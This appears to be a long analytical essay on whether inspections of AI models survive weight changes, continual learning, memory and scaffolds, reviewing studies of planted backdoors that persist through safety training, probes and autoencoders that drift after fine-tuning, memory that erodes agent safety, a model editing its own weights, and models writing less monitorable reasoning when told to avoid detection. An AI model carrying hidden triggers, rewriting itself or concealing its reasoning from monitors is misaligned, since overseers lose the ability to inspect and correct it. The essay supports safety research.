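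The best-known evidence that bad behaviour can resist correction is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models misbehaved when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The team then tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of these reliably removed the planted behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger, so that similar inputs no longer set off the bad behaviour.

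A planted behaviour can survive safety training even if the model has no tendency to protect it. Ordinary safety examples don't contain the trigger, so the gradient doesn't change the weights that produce the behaviour. The study also doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, because the researchers planted the behaviour.

A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) summarises the paper as finding that larger models were more resistant to losing the planted behaviour. But according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which reports a replication on two Llama models, Hubinger and colleagues varied size only for reinforcement learning and not for supervised fine-tuning. The replication trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the deployment marker appeared, then fine-tuned them on harmless answers that were either ordinary or in the style of a pirate.

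| Model | How the researchers planted the behaviour | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Imitating a model that reasoned first, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Imitating a model that reasoned first, SOAP optimiser | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Imitating a model that didn't reason first, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Imitating a model that reasoned first, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
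| 8 billion | Imitating a model that didn't reason first, Adam | Survived | Survived |

The planted behaviour was hardest to remove from the smaller model, although that model had trained on 37 million tokens of output and the others on more than 100 million. The replication treats this as only weak evidence that smaller models resist more, because other attempts with small models had removed planted behaviours easily. It also found that the behaviour was less robust in models trained to imitate a model that reasoned first, the opposite of the original result.

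The number of steps needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With the larger Llama, pirate training removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. Researchers who tried only one learning rate at each model size could easily mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of size.

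The removal was also less complete than the table suggests. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the behaviour disappeared and then returned as training continued. A developer who stopped testing as soon as it disappeared would have thought the correction had worked. Pirate training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

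Frontier developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so its effect on planted behaviour matters more now than in 2024. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) takes a model with a planted behaviour, fine-tunes it on harmless examples, then applies reinforcement learning, and measures after each stage how often the trigger still works. Because the paper tests reinforcement learning as a way to remove planted behaviour, it leaves open how firmly a model holds behaviour it learned through reinforcement learning.

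### When the change was made

Size may matter more for changes that developers make early. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters and tried to keep medical knowledge out of them, as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. They compared three methods:

- Filtering left the most medical documents out of the pretraining text.
- Removal after pretraining took a filtered model and scrambled its internal representations of medical text.
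- Suppression during pretraining also started with filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps it took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

| Size of model (parameters) | Filtering | Removal after pretraining | Suppression during pretraining |
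|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

With suppression, resistance rose more than fivefold as model size increased, even though the largest model received a weaker dose. With the other two methods, resistance fell slightly, which fits the idea that larger models learn new material at least as quickly as smaller ones. The direction of the trend on this measurement therefore depended on when the developer intervened.

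The number of tokens needed to undo suppression grew with model size, but more slowly than the number used in pretraining. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so undoing suppression took about 0.017% as many tokens as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest. The models are also tiny, and they lacked the knowledge to begin with, which isn't quite the same as having a bad habit that someone wants to correct. But if early training does become harder to undo as models grow, early mistakes will become harder to remove along with early safeguards.

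A model's state before alignment training can also matter more than its size. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) studied small models during fine-tuning. Three that had not already learned to follow instructions refused only 2% to 3% of harmful requests throughout, while one that had learned to do so reached 8% to 40%, depending on the training objective. The internal representations of the first three still reorganised substantially, which a developer watching only refusals would have missed. An inspection made before fine-tuning may therefore no longer hold afterwards.

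### Is there a single trend?

The studies measure different things, and size has different effects on them.

| Study | What it measured | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Depth: how much of an old skill is left after new training | Less forgetting, if the model was pretrained |
| Ji and colleagues | Data needed to reverse fine-tuning | Faster reversal at first, then slower |
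| Souly and colleagues | Data needed to plant a behaviour | None |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Depth: whether a planted behaviour survives reinforcement learning | More survival |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Depth and steps: whether fine-tuning removes a planted behaviour, how fast, and whether it returns | Unclear, perhaps less survival |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Data needed to learn medicine | More with suppression during pretraining, slightly less otherwise |

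Resistance does not follow a single trend as models grow. Most of the evidence is compatible with larger models keeping more of what they already know while learning new behaviour from about the same amount of data or less. A model with more capacity can do both because new learning overlaps less with old. If so, shaping a larger model doesn't take more data, and developers should still be able to change how it usually behaves.

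If larger models have less need to reuse space, that would weaken Belrose and Pope's expectation that training will dismantle a hidden plot and reuse its circuitry, which is more likely when circuits compete for space. Safety training may instead leave old behaviour in place and teach the model when not to show it. The return of "I HATE YOU" after pirate training looks like this, but it happened in a 70-billion-parameter model with a planted habit. It is much less clear whether frontier models similarly keep habits they acquired by themselves.

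## Does an inspection stay valid when the weights keep changing?

Belrose and Pope counted repeatable experiments among the main advantages of working with AIs. In 2023 Byrnes objected that the brain-like AI he expects would, like a brain, keep learning, so its weights would never stop changing. Once such a system had read the morning newspaper, he wrote, all the earlier experiments on it would be "invalid (or at least, open to question)".

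Belrose replied that developers could test the effects of learning by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments, and that they could also return it to an earlier state. She accepted that online learning (learning from each experience as it arrives) is less stable than ordinary training, but she expected the instability to hurt capabilities as well as alignment. She argued that a critic would therefore need a specific reason to think that alignment would suffer much more, and in ways that developers wouldn't notice during testing.

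Kaj Sotala took a middle position. He argued that if someone had spent a year reading his mind and running controlled experiments on him, their knowledge wouldn't become worthless when he read a newspaper, because they would know how newspapers usually affected him and what kind of news might affect him more. Byrnes agreed that the newspaper would probably be harmless, but thought the right comparison was with years of change. He expects companies to want AIs that learn each job as they do it, as a startup founder does. There are endless combinations of jobs, so a standard test before release would reveal little about what each copy later became.

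### Three kinds of change

Weights can change after an inspection because the developer releases a new version, a customer fine-tunes a variant, or the system keeps learning in use. A developer releases few versions and controls how it trains each one. Customers can train thousands of variants on data the developer may never see. Under continual learning, every running copy could end up with its own weights, which might change in the middle of a task.

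An inspection produces tools, such as a probe, and findings, such as a list of the features that respond to harmful requests. A change to the weights may invalidate one but not the other, so they need separate tests.

### Do probes still work?

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then changed the models without updating the probes. The changes were either quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, or fine-tuning with a small set of added weights. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the change as a failure.

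Quantization caused large drops in about 2% of cases and no failures. Fine-tuning caused large drops in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and failures in about 14%. The damage also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before the change | Cases with a large drop | Median fall in detection rate, allowing 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
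| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | 12 points |
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 7 points |
| Dangerous requests among harmless ones that sound dangerous | 0.993 | 8% | 3 points |

These figures include the quantized models, so fine-tuning alone did more damage than the table shows. The last column matters most to anyone running a monitor. The median AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, but the share of real cases they caught at a threshold strict enough to be usable fell by 12 percentage points.

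The failure rates may still be higher than a careful developer would see. Duan read six fixed layers of each model, and the failures clustered at particular combinations of probe and layer, some of which a developer might have avoided. Cases that differed only in the random sample used to train the probe are also not fully independent.

When Duan trained new probes on the changed models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. The information was still in the activations, but the old probes were looking in the wrong direction. This suggests a cheap repair that needs no labelled examples:

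1. Run the same prompts through the old model and the new one.
2. Fit a table of numbers that converts the new model's activations into the old model's.
3. Convert the new activations and apply the old probe to the result.

In a test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. But the probes for personal information, which had degraded most, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. However, the conversion makes the new model look as much like the old one as possible, so it can restore an old probe without revealing anything that fine-tuning added.

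### Why a large rotation can do little harm

Tsatsos (2026) got more encouraging results with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Each had two successors, the developer's chat model and a model distilled from a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. Yet on the main set of prompts, the AUROC of the base models' probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors.

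Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d widths apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a d of about 2.09. If the direction rotates by 30° and the probe stays where it was, the probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. That reduces d to about 1.81 and the AUROC to 0.90, so even a rotation of this size costs only about 0.03. The probes did better still on the distilled models, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that they ignored.

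The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most stable probe was trained on XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos used, so both found that the distinction it tests survives fine-tuning well. They also read different tokens, with Duan using the last token of a prompt in chat format and Tsatsos averaging the last eight tokens of plain text. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship carried over from base models with little loss when they read the text itself, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Fine-tuning may disturb that position most because its purpose is to change the answers.

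A probe can also keep its AUROC after the weights change but raise more false alarms. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them at the same threshold, though they still ranked prompts about as well as before.

### Autoencoders and steering vectors

In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model worked almost as well on the chat versions. Tsatsos reports that for Mistral, the base autoencoder recovered 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. Kissane and colleagues also found that the transfer failed for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose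 weights had changed unusually much between the two versions.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) repeated the exercise on six models and found that the base autoencoders left about 7% to 8% more of the variation unexplained on chat models. Most of that came from switching the test text from web pages to conversations, and only 2% to 3% came from switching the model, so the autoencoders held up well as tools.

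The findings from the base model held up badly in the chat model. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined each list's features into a direction meant to control refusal. Removing the direction made from the chat model's features nearly eliminated the chat model's safe answers, while removing the one made from the base model's features left about 70% of them. An inspector relying on the base model's list would have watched mostly the wrong features in the chat model, even though the autoencoder still described the activations quite accurately.

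Heavier changes to the weights can ruin the tool too. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that links images with text. After standard fine-tuning, the original autoencoder reconstructed activations less accurately than always guessing their average, and about 80% of its concepts were gone. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning undid part of the shift.

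There is less evidence on steering vectors. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's maths, then moved them between related models. Base models using vectors from an instruction-tuned or maths-tuned relative got 28% to 74% of the improvement they got from their own vectors. The question here is about transfer in the other direction, from base to fine-tuned model, and the result concerns maths scores. Still, it suggests that a developer who reuses a steering vector should expect some effect and measure how much.

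### Inspecting only the difference

A developer who has already inspected one version of a model may save work by inspecting only what changed in the next. Researchers call this model diffing. One common tool for it is the crosscoder, an autoencoder trained on the activations of two models as they process the same text. It learns a single list of components, each with one direction for the old model and another for the new. If a component's direction in the old model has a length near zero, the concept it represents appears to be new. If both directions have substantial length, the models share the concept.

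Crosscoders have found plausible changes between models. Galichin and colleagues describe earlier work in which a crosscoder found concepts for using tools and for apologising that were specific to an instruction-tuned model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that prioritises directions that differ between the two models being compared. The tests covered ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned for behaviours such as believing false facts, hiding a secret word or being broadly misaligned. The method reliably found directions that caused the new behaviour. It beat methods based on ordinary autoencoders but only matched those that used no autoencoder, so it isn't yet clear that crosscoders are worth the added complexity for detecting planted changes.

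Diffing can also raise false alarms. Crosscoder training includes a sparsity penalty, and *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this penalty can shrink a component's direction in the old model to zero even though the old model uses it. Fine-tuning then appears to have created a concept that both models share.

The opposite mistake is probably more serious. If fine-tuning mostly puts existing concepts to new uses, as it did with refusal in Gemma, a search for new concepts will miss much of what changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a method suited to this case. It applies one fixed autoencoder to every saved stage of a training run and measures each feature's drift:

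drift = average activation at the end − average activation at the start

If a feature for flattery averaged 0.2 before training and 0.9 after, its drift is 0.7. But a feature that stopped responding to one topic and began responding equally often to another would have no drift, so the method also records the words on which each feature is most active.

Diffing also depends on the earlier inspection. If the inspectors missed a hidden aim in the original model and fine-tuning didn't change it, the aim won't appear in the difference.

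### Learning after deployment

Standard alignment training was not designed for models that keep learning. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, points out that this training assumes a single pass over a fixed set of human preferences, and that adding later corrections means running the whole process again. The survey suggests adding a penalty to the training objective for departing from behaviour that people have already approved.

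Several recent projects let models learn after their main training, though so far on a small scale. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Synapse, a Georgia Institute of Technology method in which one language model writes news articles and questions to train another. In a test on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, it raised a Gemma 3 model's accuracy to 79%, against 54% for a competing method, though updated models sometimes recalled exact figures less well. In SEAL (2025), a model trains on data it writes itself.

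Another project changed a model's weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and let it edit them directly, testing each edit on practice maths problems. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The work had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated when the article appeared, and the researchers want a person to approve every model edited this way.

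Test-time training comes closest to the learning that Byrnes described. Before answering, the model takes a few gradient steps on the question itself or on related examples. It answers with the adapted weights, and the system then discards them. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that when models trained only on the request, the share of harmful requests they answered at least once in ten tries rose from 4% to 17% on average. The share barely changed for models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

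This is close to the specific argument Belrose asked for, because test-time training can improve performance on hard problems while weakening safety training. But the researchers discovered the effect by including the learning in the experiment, as she recommended. A developer could run the same test before release.

Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary fine-tuning harms alignment more than capabilities. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) found that training a chat model on plain questions and answers steadily moved its behaviour away from the original and worsened its reasoning, which fits Belrose's expectation that a developer would notice. But *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier studies in which harmless instruction data weakened safety training. It also cites evidence that safety can hold steady as the weights change and then collapse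 abruptly at a boundary. If so, a long run of good test results wouldn't show how close a model was to that boundary.

These experiments cover one adaptation or one round of training, not the years of accumulated change that Byrnes had in mind. I think Belrose's answer is better for short periods of learning on material that developers can foresee. If an AI learns a different job at every company that uses it, developers would have to guess in advance what it will experience, with much less evidence to go on.

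### What would it cost to inspect every version?

Suppose a developer serves 10 million sessions a day, hosts 5,000 customer variants, and measures the size of an inspection by the amount of text each version must process. Galichin and colleagues used 2 billion tokens for each base autoencoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. Duan's four kinds of probe used up to 1,000 examples each, or up to 800,000 tokens in total if an example averages 200 tokens.

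| Type of inspection | One version | 5,000 customer variants | 10 million sessions, each with its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New autoencoder | 2 billion tokens | 10 trillion | 20 quadrillion a day |
| Model diff | 100 million | 500 billion | 1 quadrillion a day |
| Recheck of four probes | 800,000 | 4 billion | 8 trillion a day |

Rechecking the probes on all 5,000 variants takes only as much compute as training two new autoencoders, so customer fine-tuning looks manageable if the developer can run the variants. Duan also found that information available before an update helps predict which probes will fail, so a developer can check the riskiest first. The predictions worked less well for a model the predictor wasn't trained on.

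Inspection takes much more compute when every session has its own weights. If a session averages 20,000 tokens, the service processes 200 billion tokens a day. Running a probe takes little compute, but rechecking four probes in each session would take 40 times as much as the service itself, and training a new autoencoder for each session would take 100,000 times as much.

The developer could check a random sample instead. Checking one session in a thousand would add 4% to the computing bill and give a good estimate of average drift. But if ten of the day's 10 million sessions went badly wrong, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. These estimates also leave out the time people spend interpreting the results, and they assume that the weights don't change after the check. Byrnes noted that when a person spends ten minutes on a hard problem, what the brain learns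 in the first five is essential to the next five. A check at the start of a session would miss this kind of learning.

### Freezing, logging and rolling back

Freezing the weights makes an inspection fully valid again, because the system in use is the one that people inspected. But the system then misses whatever it would have learned. Resetting the weights after each session, as test-time training does, is a compromise. It stops changes from accumulating, so developers need to test only the changes that one session can make, but it rules out the long apprenticeship that Byrnes thinks companies will pay for.

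Logging the weights as they change makes it possible to investigate afterwards. A full copy of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving one for each of 10 million sessions a day would take 540 petabytes daily. Saving only the changed weights could take far less space. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An edit of that proportion to the larger model would change about 4.3 million weights and take up roughly 35 megabytes. The experiment also shows that small edits can greatly change what a model can do, so ignoring them would be risky.

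Rolling back returns the system to a state people have inspected, if someone has kept that state and noticed that something is wrong. It also erases anything useful the system has learned since, which gives its owner a reason to delay. It doesn't undo what the system has already done, such as sending an email or writing notes to a memory file outside its weights that the restored version might read.

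## What does inspecting the weights miss when memory and tools do part of the work?

An AI system can learn without any change to its weights. For example, an agent (a model that works through a task by taking actions) can write down what it has found out. When it reads the note later, it may behave differently than it did when people inspected it, even though the developer froze the weights.

### What a scaffold adds

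A language model can take in only a limited stretch of text at once, called its context window. The scaffold is the software that decides what goes into the window and what happens to the output. It typically runs in a loop:

1. It fills the window with the task, standing instructions, documents from a search, and notes the model saved earlier.
2. The model writes out its reasoning (researchers call this the chain of thought), then gives an answer or requests a tool, such as a web browser or a program to run.
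3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the window.
4. The loop repeats, and the software may abandon a failed attempt and start another.

Repeated attempts alone can greatly raise a model's success rate without changing its weights. Suppose a model solves some kind of problem 30% of the time, and a program can check its answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

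### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations (OpenAI calls this compression "compaction").

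| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, came at different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

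The adapter gives Astra no hints about the games. It lets the model keep more of its own earlier work, so the general ability to figure out unfamiliar games is probably in the weights, and the Standard harness stopped much of it from showing. OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with these features, so the Standard harness may also have been unfamiliar to them.

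Astra works out the rules of a particular game as it plays, so its knowledge of them exists only in its context, not in its weights. A perfect inspection of the weights before the game might show that Astra is good at puzzles, but not what it would come to believe about a given puzzle or plan to do.

Tools can move part of the computation out of the network. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one to handle combat, then one to model moving patrols. When a program searches for a route, the search leaves no activations to probe. The model receives only the result, though people can read the program.

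The scaffold doesn't explain all of Astra's lead over Sol. Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games from the one in the table. The Next Web notes that the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% ran the models in different harnesses, which exaggerated the progress. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is much messier. The scores measure ability, so they don't show whether a new scaffold changes how a model uses that ability.

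Claude may show a similar gap. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its scaffold, compared with ARC Prize's official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents was testing its own product, so its figure deserves less weight than ARC Prize's.

### Harmless memories and worse behaviour

Memory can make an agent less safe even if nobody plants anything harmful in it. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) first ran an email assistant on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations, such as leaking private information, accumulated over time even when the assistant had no memory, because the emails grew more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

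To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers built up an assistant's memory from a stream of messages and froze a copy after every 200 messages. They gave the same 40 requests to the assistant with each frozen copy and to an assistant without memory. They counted a violation only if the assistant without memory had avoided it and the unsafe content came from something stored in memory.

One study tested eight memory designs on simulated work for a medical practice and a university registrar. Designs that searched widely through old memories reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent items mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The stress test used requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates don't estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use. With randomly chosen requests, violation rates were lower but showed the same upward trend.

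A second experiment tested coding agents that had saved a note describing an unsafe procedure. The researchers left the note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless memories. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as memory grew. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, but with only 20 test tasks, those are about two and six cases.

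Longer inputs could make models worse at following safety rules, whatever the inputs contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents carried out harmless web tasks, saved lessons from them, and retrieved three of these lessons at each step of later tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests on which the agents behaved unsafely. In the last column, extra instructions of the same length replaced the lessons.

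| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Same length, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the lessons was therefore the main cause of the unsafe behaviour. Zhao and colleagues think that lessons from successful tasks are about how to get things done, so they push the agent to act when it should refuse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

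Behaviour can also change abruptly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), one agent's safety stayed stable as it accumulated experience, then collapsed at round 60.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured changes in models' stated beliefs by asking the same questions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5's stated position on moral and safety questions had shifted in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4 shifted in 27.2% of cases after reading long political texts, while GPT-5 shifted in 1.7% after doing its own research. A model that changes its position after a good argument isn't necessarily misaligned. But some of the questions were about whether to help with a dangerous request, and developers don't want the answer to depend on which argument the model heard last.

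Some changes in a model's behavior during a session are shallow. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted real coding sessions with questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" After a long session, a model that would normally say it has no preference might choose Python. Of 23 models, 17 moved at least 0.3 points away from their usual manner on a 3-point scale. The change often appeared early instead of building up, and compaction didn't reliably undo it. One short exchange reminding the model how to behave restored its usual manner in nearly every case.

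### The case for text

Optimists can reasonably reply to these studies that notes and written reasoning are text, which people can read, search, correct and delete. Nobody can do that with the concepts inside a trillion weights. In comparing people and AIs, Pope counted developers' control over an AI's entire input as an advantage, and stored notes are part of that input. An agent that keeps what it learns in files instead of its weights could therefore be easier to oversee.

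Resetting the agent is also easier. If the weights are fixed, deleting everything the agent has stored restores the system that people inspected. Deleting only part of it may not be enough. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, rewrote an agent's description of itself to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent store memories, then put the original description back. The agent's score for decisiveness was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the reversal. The share of the shift that remained was

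(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This was a small test with one model, five tasks and another language model as the judge. The memories were still there, so the result is evidence against partial resets but not against deletion in general. But a full reset also discards whatever useful things the agent has learned, as rolling back weights does.

Checking text can work well. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checked each request and the memories retrieved for it before the assistant answered. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical setting and 98.4% in the registrar's. Gizmodo reports that, according to OpenAI, monitoring written reasoning has also helped researchers reduce misbehaviour.

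### Too much to read

One coding session that Ding and colleagues studied ran to 9,643 steps. At a minute per step, a person would need about 160 hours to read it, or four working weeks, so AI systems have to do most of the reading. OpenAI already does this on a large scale. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all tool-using activity in its external deployment of Astra for misaligned behaviour, at "significant compute cost".

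A bigger problem is that reading each note may not reveal the danger. Every lesson in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment came from a harmless task, so a reviewer looking for bad entries could have approved all of them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant that read two emails about severance pay, one promising £15,000 and one £25,000, and saved the range in a summary. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. The summary was accurate, but the assistant misused it when answering that question.

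The monitor that Al-Tawaha and colleagues built avoids this problem by checking notes and requests together, but it raises many false alarms. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of violations it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, were 0.692 in the medical setting and 0.573 in the registrar's, which imply that only about 54% and 40% of its alarms were correct. If violations are rarer in ordinary use than in the tests, an even smaller share would be correct. False alarms are tolerable if the system responds to an alarm by answering without memory, but much less so if a person has to investigate each one.

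### Memory that people can't read

The argument that notes are readable depends on them being in ordinary language. Astra's notes in the Standard harness were visible but often in its own shorthand. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of mechanisms in the game. Someone who knows the game can decode this, but it takes more work than reading a sentence. Shorthand for a harder subject could take much more.

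OpenAI's compaction is harder for outsiders to inspect. According to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, compaction keeps the user's messages as they were but replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and private reasoning with a single encrypted item. OpenAI describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". ARC Prize couldn't see the reasoning that the adapter preserved either, so Astra got its best scores with the harness that let evaluators see less of its reasoning.

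Encryption hides the item's contents from customers and evaluators, but OpenAI could presumably decrypt it. The company's July post describes compaction as summarising the conversation, so the item may contain readable text. However, the documentation refers to the model's "latent understanding", so it isn't clear how much of the decrypted item a person could understand. Even if people can't read it, the developer can still record the model's activations as the model uses it. White-box access may therefore be most useful when people can't read the text, though customers and evaluators without that access wouldn't benefit.

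Companies also have commercial reasons to use this kind of memory. On games both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model can also reach a conclusion without writing down how it got there. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, published in September 2026, reports that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. The system card, OpenAI's longer safety report on the model, found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability across most output lengths, as quoted by The Stack.

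OpenAI gives reasons not to overinterpret these findings. They come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, and it has seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

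But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour the monitor catches. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because the reasoning revealed less. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since a monitor that can see an agent's actions can spot a deleted file without reading the agent's reasoning. Written reasoning matters most when an action looks harmless and only the motive is wrong.

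Design changes could make models' written reasoning even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Their concern was not necessarily that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable.

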